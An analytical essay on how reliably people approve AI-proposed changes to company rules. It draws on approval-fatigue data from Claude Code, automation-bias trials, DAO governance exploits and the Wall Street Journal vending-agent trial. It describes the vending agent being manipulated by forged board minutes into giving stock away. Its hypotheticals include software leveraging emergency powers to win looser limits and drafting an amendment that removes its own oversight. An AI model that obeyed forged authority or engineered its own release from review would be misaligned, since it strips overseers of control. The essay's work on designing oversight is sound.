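### How often people approve an AI agent's requests

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, traditionally asked users for permission before it ran commands or modified files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests and warns of "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the acceptance rate at 97 per cent.

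A high approval rate proves little, because most of the agent's commands are safe. Anthropic therefore also reports a controlled study in which 1,053 paid testers used the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. They stopped the command only 13.6 per cent of the time. The rate was about 17 per cent early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

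The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users or directors. Anthropic also published the study to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, and the testers' poor performance supports that decision. The exact rates may therefore be a poor guide to a boardroom. The decline over a session is more relevant, since a head of finance with 40 proposals a day would also see one routine request after another.

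The automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The humans stopped only six that it allowed, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. A software check before human review could therefore catch most obvious dangers, but a proposal to lower a quorum from five to three is not an obvious danger of this kind.

The automatic check also does not always correctly identify what a person has agreed to. In Anthropic's tests, an earlier version missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond users' instructions. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks the agent to clean up some code hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the code's history. Similarly, a board that approves a $60,000 limit for one plant manager hasn't approved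 it for every manager. Anthropic still recommends human review where the stakes are high.

According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users had avoided permission requests by using a mode that skips the checks or by telling the agent to stop asking about a common type of command. A company that overloads its approvers should expect similar workarounds, such as a busy director lending her signing key to an assistant.

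### Automation bias

Automation bias can affect trained reviewers with only a handful of cases. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

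The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations that half of the doctors received. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for those who received error-free recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The doctors had 20 hours of training and could choose whether to use the AI, but this didn't protect them from the errors. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

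Experience helps people catch an AI's errors, but perhaps less than a board of veteran directors would hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent.

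Reviewing company documents is closer to a director's work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 Americans check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from corporate reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted the errors. People caught some types of error much more often than others.

| Planted error | Share that people caught |
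|---|---|
| A misspelt or invented figure | 82% |
| A figure from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| A figure that broke the rules on what to count | 31% |

A director checking a new spending limit would probably notice a mistyped digit, as most of these participants did. She might well miss a definition that no longer counts delivery charges, because she would have to understand the rule to see the problem. Most of the more harmful changes to governance rules are also hard to spot without understanding the rule.

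Participants who had to supply the correct figure whenever they reported an error reported fewer errors. They also raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy didn't fall. A company that makes directors draft a replacement for every proposal they reject can therefore expect fewer rejections, including fewer justified ones. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, though it was only 75 pence.

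Beck and colleagues found that people sceptical of AI were more accurate than people who liked it, mainly because they overlooked fewer errors, though they also rejected more correct figures. Mao and colleagues' experiment showed a similar pattern on flawed proposals, but in simulated boards rather than real people. The example company might therefore want at least one sceptic among its approvers, even if she slows the others down.

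Other research is more hopeful. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. In all four, experts did tasks from their own work, and the studies that found the bias under similar conditions found much weaker evidence of it. Many of the others used online workers who had no stake in the answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public, reports rates of automation bias below 10 per cent in both groups. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help were almost indistinguishable from those of doctors who didn't. That is some evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show whether the doctors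 would have caught a wrong suggestion.

Directors have a stake in the result, which should make them more careful than online workers. But few are experts in drafting rules for software, and the changes can be hard to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Giving directors more time may not solve this. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether time pressure increases automation bias. A director who doesn't know what to check can also spend an hour on a draft without finding the flaw.

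### Tornado Cash and the text that takes effect

Even attentive approvers can approve something other than what takes effect. Tornado Cash is a service that obscures the origin of cryptocurrency payments, and a DAO votes on changes to its code. In May 2023 its voters approved an upgrade that the proposer had described as the same as one they had already passed. According to The Block's *Attacker uses malicious proposal to take over Tornado Cash governance* (2023), the proposer had added something to the code. Once the upgrade passed, it gave the proposer 1.2 million votes, enough to control every later decision.

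*be careful what you vote for* (2023) compares this with ballot measures in California, where voters read a description but vote on changes to the law. Few people can tell from reading a law or a piece of code exactly what it will do in every case. The example company's directors would be in the same position if they read a one-page summary of a new quorum rule and signed the code that implements it.

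Blockworks' *Hijacker's Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle?* gives a different account, in which the attacker replaced part of the code after the vote. A careful comparison with the earlier upgrade could have exposed the addition if it was there all along, but if the attacker made the replacement later, even voters who read every line could not have seen it before approving the proposal.

The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023) reports that the attacker took 483,000 of the organisation's tokens and exchanged most of them for about $890,000. The attacker then proposed returning control to the original voters, and the proposal passed by 517,000 votes to none. The attacker had more than twice that many votes, so the original voters probably couldn't have regained control without the attacker's cooperation. A corporation whose directors approved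 a change because of a false description could at least ask a court to set the change aside.

### Forged approval in a vending business

The Wall Street Journal showed in late 2025 what can happen when a system doesn't check who has authorised a decision. Its newsroom let Claudius, an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude, run a vending machine. Claudius ordered stock, set prices and dealt with nearly 70 journalists through a chat channel. One of them accused it of breaking a fake company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius cut every price to zero, and the business was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

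Anthropic then supplied a newer version and a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, to act as chief executive and supervise Claudius. This worked for a while. Then a reporter produced forged notes of a board meeting, which named her colleagues as directors. According to the notes, the board had suspended the chief executive's power to approve decisions and halted all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to the chief executive, which accepted it after some discussion, and everything became free again.

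The trial was partly a game, and Anthropic wanted the journalists to find weaknesses. Anthropic and its partner, the startup Andon Labs, suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its instructions as the conversation got longer. Anthropic also said the model had fewer safeguards than the version its customers use. Newer models would probably be harder to fool with such clumsy forgeries.

But a good enough forgery of a board resolution looks like a real one, so even a more intelligent system couldn't verify the board's approval by reading the document. People have the same problem with a convincing fake email from the chief executive. The example company's purchasing system should therefore raise the spending limit only when it has the directors' digital signatures, however official a document looks.

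### Green's objection to human oversight

Green (2021) argues that requiring human oversight can be harmful as well as ineffective. He surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them. The policies nevertheless make flawed algorithms look acceptable, because a human is supposed to catch the mistakes. When a mistake gets through, the agency and the software's supplier can blame that human.

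The example company could easily fall into this. It might tell its shareholders that a human approves every change to its rules, which would be true even if the head of finance spent 90 seconds on each. If a harmful change then took effect, she would be on record as having approved it, although the directors had bought the software and set her workload. Without the assurance of human approval, the shareholders might have objected to the software.

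Green's alternative is institutional oversight, which has two stages. An agency must first justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. This justification must then be open to democratic review by the public before the agency adopts the algorithm. In a company, the board could similarly test its reviewers before letting software draft rules, and put the results to shareholders. Fasken reports a related forecast that directors' duty of care will come to focus less on individual decisions made with AI and more on the design of the systems that produce them.

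This objection is a good reason not to assume that approval works, but a weaker reason to abandon it. People affected by a government algorithm often can't refuse it, but a company can stop using drafting software and write its own rules. Removing the human approver would also leave the company with the same flawed software and one fewer chance to stop it. If the reviewers fail their test, the company should reduce their workload or restrict what the software may draft.

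### Making approvals more reliable

One response is to send people fewer, larger proposals. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents but only 3 per cent of its requests to perform a single action, according to Anthropic. They may study plans more closely, though a plan also contains more to disagree with, and rejecting it before the work starts wastes little effort. But if the software bundles 30 rule changes together, a director who objects to one has to reject all 30 or approve the one she opposes. The company should let her remove individual changes, and it should group them by subject so that she can see their combined effect.

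For important changes, directors could also decide before they see the software's draft. For example, they would read the evidence about split orders and write down the spending limit they would choose. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which this kind of procedure reduced over-reliance on AI. The procedure takes extra effort, so it suits a new quorum rule better than 40 minor proposals a day.

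Directors who can't read code need plain-language summaries, but those summaries need an independent check. The example company could have a second program list every difference between the old and new code, and have a person compare the list with the summary. If the summary mentions only a higher limit but the list also includes a change to who may approve emergencies, that person sends the proposal back. If The Block's account of Tornado Cash is right, such a comparison could have revealed the addition.

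According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. So the summary should contain something a director can verify in a minute, such as five real orders and what the new rule would do with each.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* provides some evidence that a second opinion from other software helps people who review AI advice. Seventy-two doctors diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, and half of the recommendations contained serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three other AI models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, although the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere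 from about 1 to 14 points. The trial can't separate the effects of the two aids because the group received both together. A company using such ratings would also have to guard against directors who simply approve everything rated green.

A company could measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some. Each month, an auditor could add a few flawed drafts to the queue and record how many the reviewers stop, after making sure that none can take effect if approved. The flaws should include misleading definitions as well as mistyped numbers, or the test will overstate how well the reviewers do. A mid-sized company would get only a rough estimate. If reviewers caught 16 of 20 planted errors, their true rate could plausibly be from about 56 to 94 per cent. Even so, the test would distinguish careful review from a rate as low as the 13.6 per cent that Anthropic's testers managed.

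Rotating reviewers could help with fatigue, since Anthropic's testers did worse as their sessions went on. But a fresh reviewer may be just as ready to trust the software, and may not know why the board refused a similar draft earlier. A sensible arrangement would keep one person who remembers past decisions on each review and rotate the others.

A company could also require two approvals. In the illustrative case of 10 harmful proposals a year, two careful reviewers who each independently caught 80 per cent would let through 0.4 on average. If each relied on the other and independently caught only 20 per cent, they would let through 6.4, which is worse than the 2 that a single careful reviewer would miss. Reviewers should therefore record their decisions separately before discussing them.

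Directors can guard against forged approvals and later substitutions by signing a hash of the exact change, provided the hash covers everything that determines how the rule will work. If the code can load another file after the vote, as Blockworks says happened at Tornado Cash, the directors have to sign that file too. Each director also has to keep her own key, because a signature made with a borrowed key proves only that somebody had access to it.

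## Which changes need approval one by one

Careful approval takes time, so a company has to decide which changes deserve it. On the strict view, an authorised human must approve every change to a governance rule separately, however small. On the graded view, the approval a change needs depends on how much harm it could do and how easily people could undo it. The example company's fourth rule is strict as written, because it covers every change to the spending limit, the quorum and the dividend formula.

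### The case for approving every change

A strict rule is easy to check because an authorised person either has or hasn't signed the new spending limit. Under a graded rule, somebody first has to classify each change as major or minor, and proposers who want to avoid review have a reason to call their changes minor.

People are also bad at judging in advance which changes matter. At Compound, a lending service run by a DAO, a change to a reward formula put well over $100 million at risk, and nobody had voted against it.

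On the strict view, if the head of finance can't review 40 changes a day, perhaps the company shouldn't be making that many. A plant manager has to know the spending limit to follow it, and a limit that changes every week is a nuisance even if each figure is slightly better than the last.

### The case for grading

Reviewing trivial changes leaves people with less attention for important ones. Suppose a review costs $500 in people's time, one change in 50 is harmful, and a careful reviewer catches 80 per cent of the harmful ones. If a harmful change to the spending limit costs $5,000 before someone reverses it, each review prevents an average loss of $80 (0.02 × 0.8 × $5,000), far less than the review costs. If a harmful change to the quorum costs $1 million, each review prevents an average loss of $16,000. These figures are invented, and whoever supplies the real ones could bias the result,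 but the gap is wide enough that, even with large errors, only the quorum change would justify its own review.

Company law already sets different approval requirements for different changes. Delaware requires a shareholder vote for a new dividend formula but not for a new spending limit. A defender of the strict view can reply that the law mostly varies who has to approve a change, not whether it needs approval.

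Rules also go out of date. Kaal (2020), in *Decentralized Corporate Governance via Blockchain Technology*, argues that organisations can use blockchain code to supervise managers and other agents more cheaply, but will lose those savings unless they keep upgrading the code as circumstances change. A spending limit also needs updating when prices rise, though a few changes a year would probably be enough.

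Reversibility is hard to judge because restoring an old rule doesn't undo what happened under the new one. The board can quickly bring back a $50,000 limit, but it can't easily return a machine that the plant installed in the meantime. Lowering the quorum is worse, since two directors could then rewrite other bylaws before their colleagues restored the old quorum.

### Compound and the repair that had to wait

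Compound lets people lend and borrow cryptocurrency and rewards them with COMP, a token whose holders can vote on changes to Compound's code. Proposal 62, which took effect on 29 September 2021, allowed voters to set separate reward rates for lenders and borrowers. It had passed by 729,781 votes to none, according to Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021). But the new code contained a fault that let some users claim far more COMP than they had earned.

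Nobody could switch the payments off. NewsBTC's *Compound Finance Suffers Bug* quotes the founder, Robert Leshner, who wrote that no controls existed to do so and any change needed a seven-day process. Compound's documentation divides the week into two days for review, three for voting and a two-day timelock, a fixed delay before an approved change takes effect. It also describes a "Pause Guardian" who can suspend borrowing and three other functions at once, but not reward payments.

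Within hours, a member proposed suspending the rewards (Proposal 63). The proposal passed, but its author cancelled it on 6 October because it would have broken other services that collected rewards automatically. According to Tally, which publishes a newsletter on decentralised governance, some voters had opposed it because they thought uninterrupted service mattered more than the money still at risk. The repair took effect on 8 October according to Compound Digest, or 9 October according to Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards*, so the faulty code ran for at least nine days.

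About 280,000 COMP was at risk at first, but the wait increased that amount because more kept flowing from a reserve into the faulty program. Crypto News Australia's *DeFi Protocol Compound Finance Looks to Restore Confidence by Passing Repair Bug* reports that someone triggered a transfer of $68.8 million into it before the repair. Users returned 163,000 COMP, left 130,000 unclaimed and kept about 200,000, worth around $60 million at the time.

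Compound's procedure made stopping a loss as slow as redesigning the reward system, which supports the graded view. But several members had checked Proposal 62 before it went to its own vote, and the fault still got through. A graded system might have been even less likely to catch it, because a reward adjustment could easily have counted as minor.

Compound responded by improving the checks before a vote, and it kept its timelock. From December 2021 it paid the security firm OpenZeppelin for continuous audits and monitoring. Webber (2022), writing for OpenZeppelin, counts 12 audits and 13 threat-monitoring programs in the first year.

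### Beanstalk and the vote that took effect at once

Beanstalk, a DAO that issues a token meant to stay worth one dollar, had the opposite problem. Its proposals could take effect as soon as they were 24 hours old and had two-thirds of the votes. On 17 April 2022, an attacker whose proposal had waited out the 24 hours borrowed about $1 billion through a flash loan, which must be repaid within the same blockchain transaction.

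In that one transaction, the attacker exchanged the money for assets that carried votes, passed the proposal, took the DAO's funds and repaid the loan. Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* puts the attacker's share of the votes at roughly 79 per cent.

Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) puts the theft at about $77 million, not counting Beanstalk's own tokens. *SoK* (2024), a study of attacks on DAOs, estimates the total damage at $182 million and the attacker's profit at $76 million.

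Veridise points out that the proposal met every formal condition in the code. The Paypers' *Beanstalk reports USD 182 mln attack* quotes a statement in which Beanstalk's leaders blamed the way the program counted votes, which gave no protection against borrowed ones. The 24-hour delay also came at the wrong point. It ran before the attacker had the votes, when the proposal may have looked harmless, and the proposal took effect as soon as it was approved. A two-day delay after the vote could have let members see the result and withdraw their money.

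Beanstalk's team shut off its voting program and restarted the service in August. According to Beanstalk DAO's *Disclosures*, five of nine human keyholders must now sign any change to the code. Under Beanstalk's *BCM Process*, members can use only votes they held when voting opened. Delaware companies similarly set a date before each shareholders' meeting, and only those who held shares on that date can vote.

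The keyholders run each change on a copy of the system to check that it matches its description. Members can still pass a change after 24 hours with two-thirds of the votes, but a program no longer puts it into effect. Beanstalk's changes now get human approval, but most of the keyholders are anonymous, so members cannot easily hold them to account.

The two cases suggest that a company should delay changes that hand out money or power, and let people halt such changes quickly. They are weaker evidence about how much delay would harm an ordinary company. If the example company's payroll program overpaid its staff, the head of finance could ring the bank, and a court could order repayment. At Compound, as Tally notes, it wasn't clear that users had to return anything. Neither DAO had let software change its rules without a vote, so we can learn little about pre-approval from their failures.

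### Four ways to authorise a change

The four designs below treat the spending limit very differently. Suppose software wants to raise it from $50,000 to $55,000.

| Design | What happens to the limit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Individual approval | It stays at $50,000 until the directors approve $55,000 | Good changes wait for the next meeting |
| Timelock with a human veto | It rises after 14 days unless a director objects | A busy director can miss the notice |
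| Pre-approved range | It rises at once, because the board has allowed anything from $45,000 to $60,000 | No human considers the new figure |
| Emergency powers | It stays at $50,000, because the software may only lower or suspend it | A false alarm can stop the plant from buying parts |

Individual approval can be quick. Delaware directors can act without a meeting if they all consent. This resembles Tally's suggestion of a shorter delay for proposals that meet a higher voting threshold. Beanstalk's 24-hour fast track also had a high voting threshold, and the attacker used it. Nobody can borrow a director's vote with a flash loan, but an attacker who stole all nine signing keys could forge unanimous consent. Someone should therefore telephone the directors before an urgent change takes effect.

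**Timelocks.** Compound's timelock delays each change after a vote has approved it. A company could also use a timelock in place of approval and count silence as consent, as in the table. The example company's fourth rule would forbid that, because no human would have approved the change. If the directors received 40 notices a day, their silence would also be little evidence of consent.

A delay does little unless somebody can cancel the change during it. In 2024 a group that had bought large numbers of COMP tokens pushed through a proposal to move about $24 million of them into a venture it controlled, according to The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections*. OpenZeppelin's *Strengthening DeFi* reports that the proposer then agreed to cancel it in return for a fee-sharing scheme for COMP holders. Compound now has a guardian, a group of keyholders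 who can cancel malicious or technically unsound proposals. In February 2026 Compound voted to extend that power to 2030, as Compound Foundation's *Extend Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2026) had proposed.

The veto should also be separate from the ordinary vote. ENS, a DAO that manages a naming system for blockchain addresses, said that cancelling a proposal went through the same process as passing one. Someone with enough votes to pass a harmful proposal could presumably also block its cancellation. As a stopgap, ENS gave 3.8 million votes to a program that could only vote against proposals.

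At the example company, any director could have the right to object to a new spending limit. An objection should send the proposal to the full board instead of blocking it. Otherwise, a single director could keep the limit at $50,000 for years.

**Emergency powers.** Compound's Pause Guardian can suspend functions but can't restart them, and can never stop users from repaying loans or withdrawing their money. Similarly, Beanstalk lets an automated monitoring service, Hypernative, remove most of Beanstalk's functions when it detects an attack, but only the human keyholders can add functions. Beanstalk DAO warns that nothing guarantees Hypernative will use this power only when it should.

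The example company's software could cut the spending limit to $10,000, or stop spending altogether, if orders to an unknown supplier suddenly jumped. Only a human could raise the limit again or let spending resume. The board should exempt safety repairs and bills the company already owes, because refusing to pay to fix a broken fire alarm could do more harm than the suspected fraud.

"Tighten" has no clear meaning for some rules. Raising the quorum from five to nine would let any one director block every decision by not attending, even though it looks like extra caution. Suspending the dividend would protect the company's cash at the expense of the preferred shareholders. Emergency powers therefore suit the spending limit much better than the other two rules.

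Software that can tighten a rule on its own can use that power to get a looser one approved. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, directors who wanted a $200,000 limit would accept $400,000 if the alternative was zero. A program that could both cut the limit to zero and draft its replacement could present directors with that choice. The company should give the two jobs to separate programs and let the board restore the old limit by a simple vote.

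The board also has to decide how long a suspension may last. OpenZeppelin (2024) describes a blockchain governance system in which a security council can lift a freeze at any time and anyone can lift it after a fixed period. A company could set that period at three days, so that a false alarm over a weekend doesn't keep the plant closed until the next board meeting, and let a director extend it.

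### Pre-approved changes to medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already uses pre-approval for medical AI. Manufacturers want to improve their software as they collect more data, but applying again for every version would be slow. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device.

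Suppose a program detects strokes in brain scans. Its plan might let the manufacturer retrain it every year, provided the new version still detects at least 95 per cent of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. If a new version detects 96 per cent, the manufacturer could release it to hospitals without another application. The manufacturer would need another application for a version that detects 94 per cent, or for one that also looks for tumours.

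Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer needs no supplementary application for changes consistent with an authorised plan, according to an FDA presentation. The manufacturer has to follow the plan exactly, and any change that is outside the plan or fails the plan's tests needs a new submission, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. RAPS (2024) quotes the FDA's requirement that it review the plan before the manufacturer makes any change under it. Because a plan has to list the updates it allows, a promise to "improve the model" would presumably not be enough.

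The example company's board could write a similar plan for its spending limit. The software could move the limit once a month, between $45,000 and $60,000, if a replay of last year's contracts showed that no more than ten additional contracts would have gone unreviewed. Any other limit would need the board's approval. Because the sums are small, a Delaware court would probably accept this as ordinary delegation.

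The comparison is imperfect because the plan removes only the regulator's repeat review. The manufacturer still has to test every update by the planned methods and under a quality system. If the example company lets software set the limit, however, it may be removing the only human review. It could partly make up for this by having an auditor check a sample of the software's changes each quarter.

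The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A provider has to put such a system through a conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the Act's requirements, and repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that keep learning after release. A change to one of these learning systems, or to its performance, isn't a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, at the initial assessment, and described it in the technical documentation.

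For many high-risk systems, the provider does the assessment itself, so the planned changes may not have been reviewed by any outsider before release. The same is largely true of a board that approves its own range. Still, neither the American nor the European provision lets a provider approve whatever a system learns. The example company could similarly let its threshold for detecting split orders move between 0.78 and 0.82, but not let reviewers' habits push it outside that range.

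### Why a range needs a cumulative cap

Suppose the board lets software raise the spending limit by up to 5 per cent a month, with no other restriction on increases. If the software uses the full allowance every month, the increases compound.

| Months since the board's approval | Spending limit | Total increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50,000 | 0% |
| 3 | $57,881 | 16% |
| 6 | $67,005 | 34% |
| 12 | $89,793 | 80% |
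| 24 | $161,255 | 223% |

The total after a year is 80 per cent rather than 60 because each rise also applies to the earlier ones. A board that would have refused a limit of $89,793 in January could find it in force the following January, without the software having broken any rule.

Individual approval doesn't solve this problem. A head of finance who compares each proposal with last month's limit might approve twelve small rises and reach the same figure. Every proposal should therefore show both the latest change and the total change since the board last considered the limit properly.

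A cumulative cap limits how far the software can move a figure from the last value humans approved. With a cap of 10 per cent, the software could raise the limit to $52,500 in the first month and $55,000 in the second, and would then need approval to go higher. The starting point must change only when humans approve a new one. If the cap restarted every January from wherever the limit then stood, rises of 10 per cent a year would add up to 61 per cent after five years. The cap should also apply to cuts, because twelve monthly cuts of 5 per cent would reduce the plant manager's limit to about $27,000.

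Even when the range is capped, short-lived changes can go unnoticed. The software could raise the limit to $55,000 on Monday, let a purchase through and lower it again on Friday, and a monthly report would not show the change. The company should log every value and restrict how often the limit can change.

Small changes to different rules can also add up. The software might raise the spending limit by 10 per cent, shorten the period for detecting split orders and narrow the definition of a material contract, all while keeping each change within its own range. Under the FDA's 2024 draft guidance for all devices, manufacturers should assess each modification separately and then their cumulative impact, according to the FDA Group. The example company could assess the cumulative impact by measuring how much its managers spend without review. If they signed contracts worth $12 million without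 review last year, the board could require fresh approval once the combined changes would have raised that total to $13 million.

### Whether approving a range means approving each change

Suppose the software moves the limit to $57,400 in March, within the approved range of $45,000 to $60,000. A defender of the range could argue that the directors have already approved this figure, because they considered the highest limit the software could set and accepted it. They can also withdraw the software's power to set the limit at any time. One careful discussion of the range may also involve more thought than a year of hurried monthly signatures.

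A defender of the strict view can reply that no human considered $57,400 or the reasons for choosing it in March. The directors may have accepted $60,000 with rising prices in mind, and would have refused it during a fraud investigation. They also had no chance to reject the new figure before it took effect. If approving a range always counts as approving every change within it, a board could allow any limit from zero to $5 million and still claim that humans approve every change.

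The strict reply is more accurate. Unlike an inflation formula, a range leaves the software a choice, and each choice changes what the plant manager may do. Directors who approve a range therefore keep authority over how far the rule can change but give up authority over each change within those limits.

For a spending limit, that is probably a reasonable trade, as long as the directors would accept any figure in the range whenever it applies. It makes little sense for the quorum, because the software would be choosing among a handful of numbers, each of which would give a different group of directors the power to act. A dividend range, such as 8 to 12 per cent of net profit at the software's discretion, would probably fail Delaware's requirement that the charter state clearly how outside facts affect shareholders' rights.

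The example company would have to amend its fourth rule before it could use a range. The new wording could allow advance approval for the spending limit only, with a cumulative cap and an end date, and require individual approval for any change to the range itself. If the directors didn't renew the range by the end date, the software could no longer change the limit, which would stay where it was.

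## Who may change the approval rule itself

Amending the fourth rule to allow a pre-approved range could be sensible, but whoever can make that amendment can also remove human approval altogether.

Suppose the software reports that the directors took 11 weeks to approve a higher spending limit. It drafts an amendment to the fourth rule so that any change it rates as low-risk takes effect without approval. The draft comes up last in a long meeting, when five of the nine directors are still there, and three vote yes. They have followed the bylaws, and authorised humans have approved the change. From the next morning, the software decides which of its own changes are low-risk, so it can raise the spending limit without the directors' approval.

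Company law would still require votes on the quorum and the dividend formula, but it would do much less to protect the spending limit or the prompts and thresholds that determine how software applies a policy. If 40 drafts are waiting for approval when the amendment passes, it could also unintentionally bring every one that the software rates as low-risk into effect at once, including some that the directors had deliberately ignored. The amendment should therefore apply only to drafts that the software submits later.

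The fourth rule doesn't list itself among the rules it protects. Adding it to the list would make clear that software can't amend it alone, but wouldn't have stopped these three directors.

### Rules of change and Ross's puzzle

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called rules for altering other rules "rules of change". The company's fourth rule and the Delaware law on amending charters are both examples. People can change most rules of change under a higher rule. A country's constitution is a harder case. No law ranks above it, so its amendment clause has to authorise its own replacement.

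In 1969 the Danish philosopher Alf Ross argued that no clause can do this without contradiction. The American philosopher Peter Suber sets out the argument in *Self-Application*, a chapter of *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990). Applied to the example company, and assuming for the moment that no law ranks above its rules, it goes like this:

1. A change is valid if, and only if, an authorised human approves it.
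2. An authorised human approves a new rule, which says that a change is valid if, and only if, the software approves it.
3. Therefore, the new rule is valid.

If the new rule is valid, human approval no longer decides whether a change is valid. This contradicts step 1, which gives the new rule its authority. A valid deduction can't start from consistent premises and contradict one of them, so Ross concluded that the clause can't lawfully replace itself.

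Hart replied that the old and new rules are never in force at the same time. Ross thought this missed the point, because it keeps the two rules from conflicting but the new one still depends on the old. Nobody, he argued, can drop a premise halfway through an argument and keep the conclusion. He proposed instead an unstated higher rule that authorises the replacement and that nobody can change.

Suber accepts that the contradiction is real but denies that it matters legally. In *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law* (1990), he argues that a rule is law because officials and the public accept it as law, not because someone can deduce it from an earlier rule. He adds that if every law needed an earlier law to authorise it, no legal system could have started. By his count, 47 of the 50 American states had changed the amending clauses in their constitutions, and no court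 had struck down any of these changes. This record is good evidence that people accept self-amendment, but weaker evidence that courts can answer Ross, because no one had put his objection to them.

### What the puzzle implies for a company

Ross had to imagine a higher rule for constitutions, but a company already has one in the statute. Delaware law gives the example company's directors and shareholders the power to change its bylaws, so the three directors didn't need the fourth rule to authorise its own replacement. Their vote would be valid on Ross's view, and also on Suber's as long as the company and the courts treated it as valid. A company therefore can't rely on logic to protect human approval from a majority that votes to remove it.

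Suber's account also implies that the removal need not be permanent. He uses Hart's distinction between two kinds of unlimited power. Someone with a "continuing" power can do anything except give up that power, while someone with a "self-embracing" power can also give it up for good. Suber argues that people can always repeal a supposedly permanent rule if enough of them stop accepting it. Delaware shareholders have a continuing power because the charter can't take away their right to change the bylaws. Even if the three directors had declared their amendment irrevocable, the shareholders could restore human approval at their next meeting.

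However, Suber was writing about laws that people apply. When a program applies the company's rules, it will keep applying the new arrangement even if the shareholders stop accepting it, until somebody with access changes the program.

### Making the rule harder to remove

The simplest precaution is to move the fourth rule from the bylaws to the charter. The three directors could then propose removing it, but the shareholders would have to agree. The company can also require more than a simple majority.

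| Where the rule is | What it takes to remove it | Who can block its removal |
|---|---|---|
| Bylaws, as now | Three directors, if five attend | Three of those five directors |
| Charter, with the default vote | The board, a majority of all voting shares and a filing | The board, or holders of half the shares |
| Charter, with a two-thirds requirement | The board, two thirds of all voting shares and a filing | The board, or holders of just over a third |
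| British articles, entrenched at 90 per cent | 90 per cent of the votes cast | Holders of just over 10 per cent of those votes |

A clause that makes a rule harder to change must itself be equally hard to change. Suppose the bylaws required seven of the nine directors to approve any change to the fourth rule, but three directors at a meeting of five could delete that requirement. Those three could then change the fourth rule by the usual vote. Suber describes a related technique, the see-saw method, in which people use one rule of change to rewrite another and then use the rewritten rule to alter the first. Under section 242(b)(4) of the Delaware Code, a greater-vote requirement in a charter can be changed only by that same greater vote. The section covers requirements for votes by directors as well as shareholders, but only if they are in the charter.

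Even a well-protected charter clause can disappear if the company changes its legal form. In 2024 the board of The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, proposed converting it from a Delaware corporation to a Nevada one. The company's charter required two thirds of the voting power to amend certain articles, including the article that set this requirement, and the Nevada charter would conflict with some of those articles. A shareholder sued, arguing that the conversion therefore needed a two-thirds vote too.

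In *Gunderson v. The Trade Desk, Inc*, Vice Chancellor Fioravanti (2024) held that a simple majority could approve the company's conversion from a Delaware to a Nevada corporation. The company's two-thirds requirement applied to charter amendments, and conversion is a separate procedure. Delaware treats each procedure in its corporate statute as independent, so a company may use one to reach a result that another would have blocked. The chief executive controlled about 49 per cent of the votes, so the proposal was almost certain to pass under a simple majority. *Chancery holds proposed conversion from Delaware corporation to Nevada corporation* (Delaware Business Court Insider, 2025) reports that the case went to the Delaware Supreme Court on appeal.

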